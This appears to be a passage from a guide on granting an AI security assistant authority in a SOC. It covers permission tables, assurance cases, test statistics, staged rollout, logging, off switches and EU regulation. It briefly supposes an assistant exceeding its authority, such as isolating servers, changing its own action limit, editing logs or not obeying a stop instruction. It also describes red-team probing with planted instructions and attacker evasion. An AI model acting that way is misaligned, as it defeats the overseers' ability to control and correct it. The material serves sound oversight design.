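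| Block the foreign address | Authorised in advance for 24 hours | The block expires |
| Quarantine the phishing email in the eleven other mailboxes | Authorised in advance; the assistant may not delete it | The email stays in quarantine |
| Remove the second phone and reset the password | Night analyst, after saving a record of the phone | The account stays disabled |
| Disconnect the payroll server | Duty manager or deputy | After 20 minutes, the assistant blocks the server's outside traffic |
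| Restore the server from a backup | Duty manager, after someone has copied the evidence | The server stays as it is |
| Send a notice to the regulator | The firm's lawyer | The system calls a named deputy well before the deadline |
| Delete logs or change the assistant's own permissions | Forbidden to the assistant | The request fails and the system alerts the analyst |

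## Assurance: what must be shown before an assistant is given authority

The engineering firm's table of permissions lets an assistant disable a clerk's account at 2 a.m. before anyone has checked its reasons. The managers who sign that table should be able to explain why they expect this to work and what would prove them wrong. Safety engineers write such an explanation as an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is reliable enough for a stated use. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms must prepare a similar document called a safety case.

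An assurance case has three parts. The claim is a statement of what the system may do and under what conditions. The evidence consists of test results, settings and records that someone else can inspect. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, usually by splitting the claim into smaller ones. A careful case also lists defeaters, which are statements that would invalidate a step in the argument if true.

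Defeaters matter because the people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that its writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A case for a SOC assistant could fail in the same way if the vendor or the manager who bought the product writes it. Someone who gains nothing from approval should try to refute the case.

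### A case for isolating staff laptops

Suppose the engineering firm wants to support the narrow claim that the assistant may isolate staff laptops, but not servers, without prior approval. That claim depends on six steps.

| Step | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can isolate only staff laptops | An engineer tries to isolate every server from the assistant's own account, and every attempt fails | The inventory lists a server as a laptop, or someone has moved a shared program onto a laptop |
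| At least 95% of the laptops it isolates are compromised | Analysts check its proposals on the firm's own alerts | The test had more attacks than usual, or new software at the firm looks like an attack |
| It usually acts before an attacker spreads | Testers carry out planted attacks and time them from the first malicious step | Logs arrive late, or real attacks differ from the planted ones |
| Nobody can use it to shut the firm down | Testers send fake alerts and planted instructions, and an ordinary program halts it after ten isolations | An attacker stays just under the limit, or the assistant can change the limit |
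| Staff can release a clean laptop within 30 minutes at any hour | Each shift runs a timed drill, including laptops at home | Nobody on the night shift has permission, or a VPN cuts the laptop off from the release order |
| The assistant in use is the one the firm tested | A record lists the versions of the model, instructions and tools | The provider changes the model without notice |

The 95% in the second step is far higher than cost alone would require. With the laptop costs and breakout time from the earlier approval formula, a five-minute wait for approval adds about $15,800 in expected damage when the laptop is compromised, so skipping approval is cheaper if more than about 39% of isolations are correct. The firm has good reason to set a much higher threshold, because the damage figure used in this calculation is a guess and employees will stop trusting a system that keeps cutting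 them off.

The same calculation explains why the claim excludes servers. If wrongly isolating a server costs $1 million, skipping a five-minute approval saves money only if the assistant is right at least about 97% of the time. To support that figure with test results, the firm would need roughly 100 server isolations without a mistake, which would take more than thirty years at three isolations a year.

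### How many tests are enough

Planted attacks are attacks that the SOC's own testers carry out or replay, so that the right answer is known. If an assistant misses a share m of such attacks, and its misses are independent, its chance of catching n in a row is

(1 − m)ⁿ.

An assistant with a miss rate of 5% or more has at most a 4.8% chance of catching all 59 cases in a test. A SOC whose assistant catches all 59 can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%.

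| Miss rate to rule out | Attacks needed if the assistant misses none | Attacks needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

The same numbers apply to wrong isolations. If the first 59 laptops the assistant proposes to isolate all turn out to be compromised, the firm has support for the 95% figure in its assurance case.

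A SOC has to choose its row and column before the test begins. If it plans for 59 attacks but extends the test to 93 if it sees one miss, an assistant that misses 5% of attacks has about a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%. If the team rewrites the instructions after each failure and runs the test up to ten times, the chance rises to about 39%, even if the assistant never improves.

Good assistants can also fail small tests. One that misses only 1% of attacks would fail the 59-attack test 45% of the time. It would fail the 93-attack test, which allows one miss, only 24% of the time, so testing the extra 34 attacks is often worthwhile.

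The maximum acceptable miss rate depends on how common attacks are. For triage, the limits calculated earlier were about 10% where 0.1% of alerts came from attacks and about 0.05% where 18% did. A test with 29 planted attacks could be enough to show that an assistant meets the first limit, but the second would take about 6,000.

#### Random checks of dismissed alerts

Planted attacks test an assistant only on attacks that the testers thought of. To find other attacks it misses, analysts have to recheck some of the real alerts it has dismissed. If 0.04% of dismissals are missed attacks, randomly rechecking 100 a day will find one every 25 days on average, but the SOC would have to wait 75 days to be 95% sure of finding at least one.

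These figures assume that the analyst recognises every missed attack. If analysts see the assistant's verdict and catch only 54% of its missed attacks, as in the phishing trial, the average wait would be 46 days. Hiding the verdict might shorten the wait to about 30 days.

Random checks are also slow to reveal that an assistant has become worse. Suppose the share of checked alerts that are missed attacks doubles to 0.08%. Over 100 days, perfect checks of 100 alerts a day would find about eight missed attacks instead of four. A SOC that raised an alarm at eight would notice the change only 55% of the time, and would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time if nothing had changed. At 20 minutes per alert, these checks would take 33 hours of work a day, the full time of more than four analysts. Most SOCs will have to check fewer alerts and rely more on planted attacks.

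#### Attackers who adapt

Both calculations treat attacks as random draws from a fixed pool, but attackers choose their techniques. Suppose an assistant catches 49 common techniques every time and always misses the fiftieth. If testers pick techniques at random, its miss rate is 2%, and it has a 30% chance of passing the 59-attack test. An attacker who discovers the gap will use the fiftieth technique every time, raising the miss rate to 100%.

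An attacker may be able to find the gap with little effort by buying the same product and trying variations in private until one gets through. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, 14 attempts give better than even odds of at least one success. At 1%, it takes 69 attempts. Reducing the average miss rate fivefold therefore makes the attacker work about five times as long, which is a modest obstacle if an AI model is generating the variations.

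Random checks have other weaknesses. An attack built to look harmless to the assistant may also fool the analyst who rechecks it. An attacker can set off many harmless alerts. If these increase dismissals tenfold, missed attacks become a tenth as common among the dismissed alerts, and the average wait before a check finds one rises from 25 days to 250. Successful techniques spread in bursts, so an attacker may have finished with the firm long before then.

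A SOC can account for this by giving some testers the assistant's instructions, a copy to practise on and a fixed period in which to beat it. It should record how much effort they needed and what the successful attacks had in common. The SOC should report these results separately from the miss rate, because no number of ordinary planted attacks can substitute for them. It should also change the planted attacks regularly. If 50 of the 59 are variations on one phishing email, the test is closer to ten attacks than to 59.

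### Four stages of testing

The firm in the laptop case can collect the evidence in four stages, because no single test can supply all of it. The firm can give the assistant more authority only after each stage.

| Stage | What the assistant may do | What the firm measures | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past incidents | Investigate old alerts in a separate copy of the logs | Attacks caught and clean laptops it would have isolated | It catches all 59 attacks in the test and never tries to isolate a server |
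| Running alongside staff | Record what it would do on live alerts, without doing it | The share of correct proposals and the time each one took | All of its first 59 proposed isolations are correct |
| Limited authority | Isolate laptops in one office during working hours, up to three a day | Real disruption, release times and wrong isolations | Fewer than three of the first 20 isolations are wrong |
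| Wider authority | Isolate any staff laptop at any hour, up to the limit of ten | The same, plus random checks and planted attacks | The firm keeps measuring for as long as the assistant has authority |

To replay past incidents, the firm gives the assistant each original alert and the logs as they stood at that moment, but withholds what analysts learned later. Repeat runs of the same incident don't count as extra attacks in the statistics above.

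Replay can test whether the assistant catches attacks, but it is a poor way to estimate what share of its isolations will be correct. Suppose the assistant handles 3,000 harmless alerts without proposing any isolations. This supports a rate of wrong isolations below 0.1% of harmless alerts. But in a SOC where 0.1% of alerts come from attacks, half the laptops it isolates could still be clean. The firm needs results from its ordinary mix of alerts, which the next stage provides.

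The assistant runs alongside staff, receiving live alerts but with no permission to act. Analysts should work without seeing its proposals, because their verdicts are the standard for judging it. A senior analyst then settles disagreements between the analysts and the assistant, and checks a sample of the cases where they agree, since they can both be wrong.

Time is the main limit. If the assistant proposes isolating three laptops a week, the firm will need about 20 weeks to collect 59 proposals and almost two years to collect the 299 that could support a claim of 99%. Microsoft can measure 99% for its own automatic containment because it pools data from many customers. A small firm could ask its monitoring provider for results from similar customers, but it would still need a shorter trial of its own to find any local software that the assistant mistakes for an attack.

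**Limited authority.** Some mistakes appear only when the assistant takes real actions. It may isolate a laptop that someone is using to present to a client, or the command to end the isolation may fail on a hotel's network. The firm wants the assistant mainly for the night, but starting in working hours means that the help desk is open.

The limit of three wrong isolations in 20 is a compromise. An assistant that is right 95% of the time would reach it by bad luck in about 8% of trials, while one that is right only 70% of the time, roughly the rate for the models in OpenSec, would reach it in 96%. By the third mistake, the firm would have lost about $60,000, so it should agree to accept that loss before the trial starts.

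The firm should widen the assistant's authority by adding offices, hours and types of laptop one at a time, so that it can trace any rise in mistakes to its cause. Authority over servers would need its own assurance case. Good results on laptops don't justify it, because servers run different software and have different normal behaviour.

### Keeping the case up to date

#### Retesting after changes

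An assurance case covers only one version of an assistant. In the triage tests described earlier, changing the model in an otherwise identical system raised the share of missed attacks from 7% to 39%. Changing the instructions can have as large an effect. A new log source, detection rule or tool can also change what the assistant does, even if the assistant itself is unchanged.

Repeating every stage after every change would be impractical, because a SOC may edit detection rules daily. The effort should depend on what changed:

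- After a new model, new instructions or a new tool, the SOC repeats the replay, then runs the new version alongside the old one before giving it authority.
- After a new detection rule or log source, it replays the alerts that the change affects.
- After a change to permissions or the inventory, it repeats the attempts to isolate servers.
- Every week, it runs a small fixed set of cases to detect changes that the provider didn't announce.

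Running 299 attacks three times each would cost only about $100 in computing, at AIDA's cost of 11 cents per alert. Preparing the attacks takes much more effort, and they lose value with use. Once engineers have adjusted the assistant's instructions to fix a missed attack, rerunning it can show whether the fault has returned, but it no longer provides new evidence of reliability. The SOC should therefore keep a separate set of attacks that the engineers never see.

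A SOC's contract should require its provider to keep a model version available for a fixed period and give notice before retiring it. The SOC should also keep the previous version of the whole assistant ready, so that a bad update doesn't force it to use a faulty assistant or go without one.

#### Complete logs

To find out why an assistant isolated a laptop, an investigator needs to reconstruct what it knew at the time. For each decision, the log should contain:

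- the alert and evidence as the assistant received them;
- the versions of the model, instructions and tools;
- every search, with its exact wording and result, including failed searches;
- the verdict, the stated confidence, the action and its target;
- the rule that authorised the action, or the person who approved it and how long that person took;
- the time of any reversal, and who made it.

As with the search records described earlier, the assistant must not be able to edit this log. A model's explanation of its decision is worth keeping, but it may not accurately describe how the model reached that decision.

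The SOC also has to keep the assistant's log for longer than intrusions typically go undetected. If it deletes records after 90 days, it will have lost those from the start of a typical espionage intrusion by the time it discovers the breach, so it can't tell whether the assistant dismissed the first alert.

#### Switching the assistant off

The most reliable way to stop the assistant is to revoke its permission to use the endpoint tool. This works even if the assistant fails to follow an instruction to stop. Someone on every shift needs to know how to do it.

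A person is still too slow to stop some failures. At the pace in the earlier example, 500 laptops in ten minutes, the assistant would reach the limit of ten in 12 seconds. The automatic limit has to stop the first series of mistakes, and a person can then use the off switch to prevent another.

When the assistant is switched off, someone has to release the clean laptops, keep the compromised ones isolated and take over its alerts. The case should specify which fixed rules and which staff will do this work. An attacker would also want to switch the assistant off, so using the off switch should immediately notify a second person.

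#### Review after errors

After the assistant wrongly isolates a machine or misses an attack, reviewers should identify which step of the assurance case failed. If the assistant isolated a clean laptop because new accounting software resembled an attack, the second step has failed for every laptop with that software. The firm could require approval for isolating those laptops and leave the assistant's other permissions unchanged. If the assistant isolated a server, the first step has failed, and the firm should withdraw all of the assistant's authority until an engineer finds the gap.

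Near misses deserve the same review as errors that cause harm. If permissions block an assistant's attempt to isolate a server, the attempt does no harm, but it shows that only one safeguard prevented an outage.

### Official guidance

Most organisations can give an assistant authority without preparing any of this evidence, because most official guidance is voluntary. The most relevant is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Five Eyes guidance whose advice on uncertain situations appeared in the previous section. CISA (2026) released it on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* page, it covers risks from an agent's own behaviour as well as from its components and connections.

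TechInformed reports that the agencies tell organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to begin with low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. The four stages follow the same principle. According to TinyFish, the guidance also tells organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until testing methods and standards mature, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". In the laptop case, this is a reason to rely more on the permissions, the limit of ten and the release drills than on the measured 95%, because those three will still keep the damage small if the 95% is wrong.

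NIST has two relevant voluntary documents. One, the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, applies to all AI. It recommends that organisations test a system before and during use, document the conditions under which the test results hold, and have a way to deactivate a system that doesn't perform as intended. The framework doesn't set an acceptable error rate.

NIST's Cyber AI Profile is more specific but unfinished. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft in December and took comments until 30 January 2026. NIST divides the subject into three areas, which are securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI. A SOC assistant falls under the second area and also needs the protections in the first. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May, and its August *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1*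 (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) still listed the profile as a draft.

In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page, which now uses "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", listed the profile's status as "Reviewing Comments". The lawyers Farmer and Abutouq write in *Cyber AI Profiles* that the next step is an initial public draft. A vendor that advertises compliance with the profile today can only be claiming compliance with an early draft.

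ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to assess risks, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct problems. An outside auditor can certify that it does. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or customer requires it. A certificate is useful evidence that someone will notice and follow up errors, but it doesn't establish how often a particular assistant is wrong, because it covers only the organisation's management.

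### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, and Article 14 requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. Most SOC assistants are probably not high-risk under the Act, so these requirements would not apply to them.

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as the water or electricity supply. However, a recital to the Act, an explanatory passage before the binding articles, distinguishes safety components from components used solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) apply this distinction to exclude from the high-risk category an AI system that monitors a power grid's networks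 and alerts security staff, and even a decoy system that neutralises threats in real time. The draft also limits the category to organisations that an EU country has formally designated as critical.

#### Assistants that might be high-risk

The exclusion is less certain for an assistant that can act on industrial equipment. The monitoring system in the Commission's power grid example works independently of the computers that control the grid, but an assistant that could disconnect a water company's control computers might endanger people by mistake. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. A recital can't override an article, so a designated water company shouldn't assume that an assistant is excluded just because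 its purpose is cybersecurity.

AI systems are also high-risk, in any industry, if employers use them to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. An assistant that looks for signs of a stolen account is probably outside this category, because it is looking for an intruder. One that scores employees as possible insider threats and passes the scores to their managers is much more likely to be inside it. A firm that gives its assistant personnel data, as Elastic does, should get legal advice on whether that use is high-risk.

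The third route covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as some medical devices. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that, under the draft guidelines, AI used for cybersecurity may fall within this route. The Commission wrote the draft before the July amendment, which narrowed the definition of a safety function, so the final version may differ.

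| Assistant | Does Article 14 apply? | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| Isolates staff laptops at the engineering firm | Almost certainly not | None |
| Monitors a power grid's networks and alerts staff | No, under the draft guidelines | None |
| Can disconnect control computers at a designated water company | Possibly | 2 December 2027 |
| Scores employees' behaviour for their managers | Probably | 2 December 2027 |
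| Forms part of a medical device that needs an outside assessment | Possibly | 2 August 2028 |

Requiring approval for each action doesn't change the classification. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that, under the draft guidelines, a system can be high-risk whether or not a person is involved. Article 14 therefore applies to a water company, but not to the engineering firm, with or without an approval gate.

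#### Dates and remaining uncertainty

The July amendment set both dates in the table. A high-risk system in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A SOC that replaces its assistant's model every few months shouldn't expect to keep this exemption for long.

The guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission acknowledges, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has promised a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy. Technical standards are also late. A company that follows the Act's official standards will be presumed to comply with it, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems. That standard covers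 quality management at companies that provide AI, so a SOC does not yet have an official standard for human oversight to follow.

#### Duties that already apply

If the engineering firm operates in the EU, Article 4 of the AI Act already applies to it. The article requires organisations that use AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, taking into account the staff's training and how they will use the AI. The July amendment made clear that organisations don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Sensible training for a night analyst would cover the assistant's known mistakes and include a drill with the off switch.

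NIS2 and DORA also apply whether or not an organisation uses AI. NIS2 requires the organisations it covers to manage cybersecurity risks and assess whether their measures work. DORA requires financial firms to record, test and approve changes to their computer systems. A bank that gives an assistant a new model without testing the change may therefore breach DORA, even if Article 14 does not apply to that assistant.
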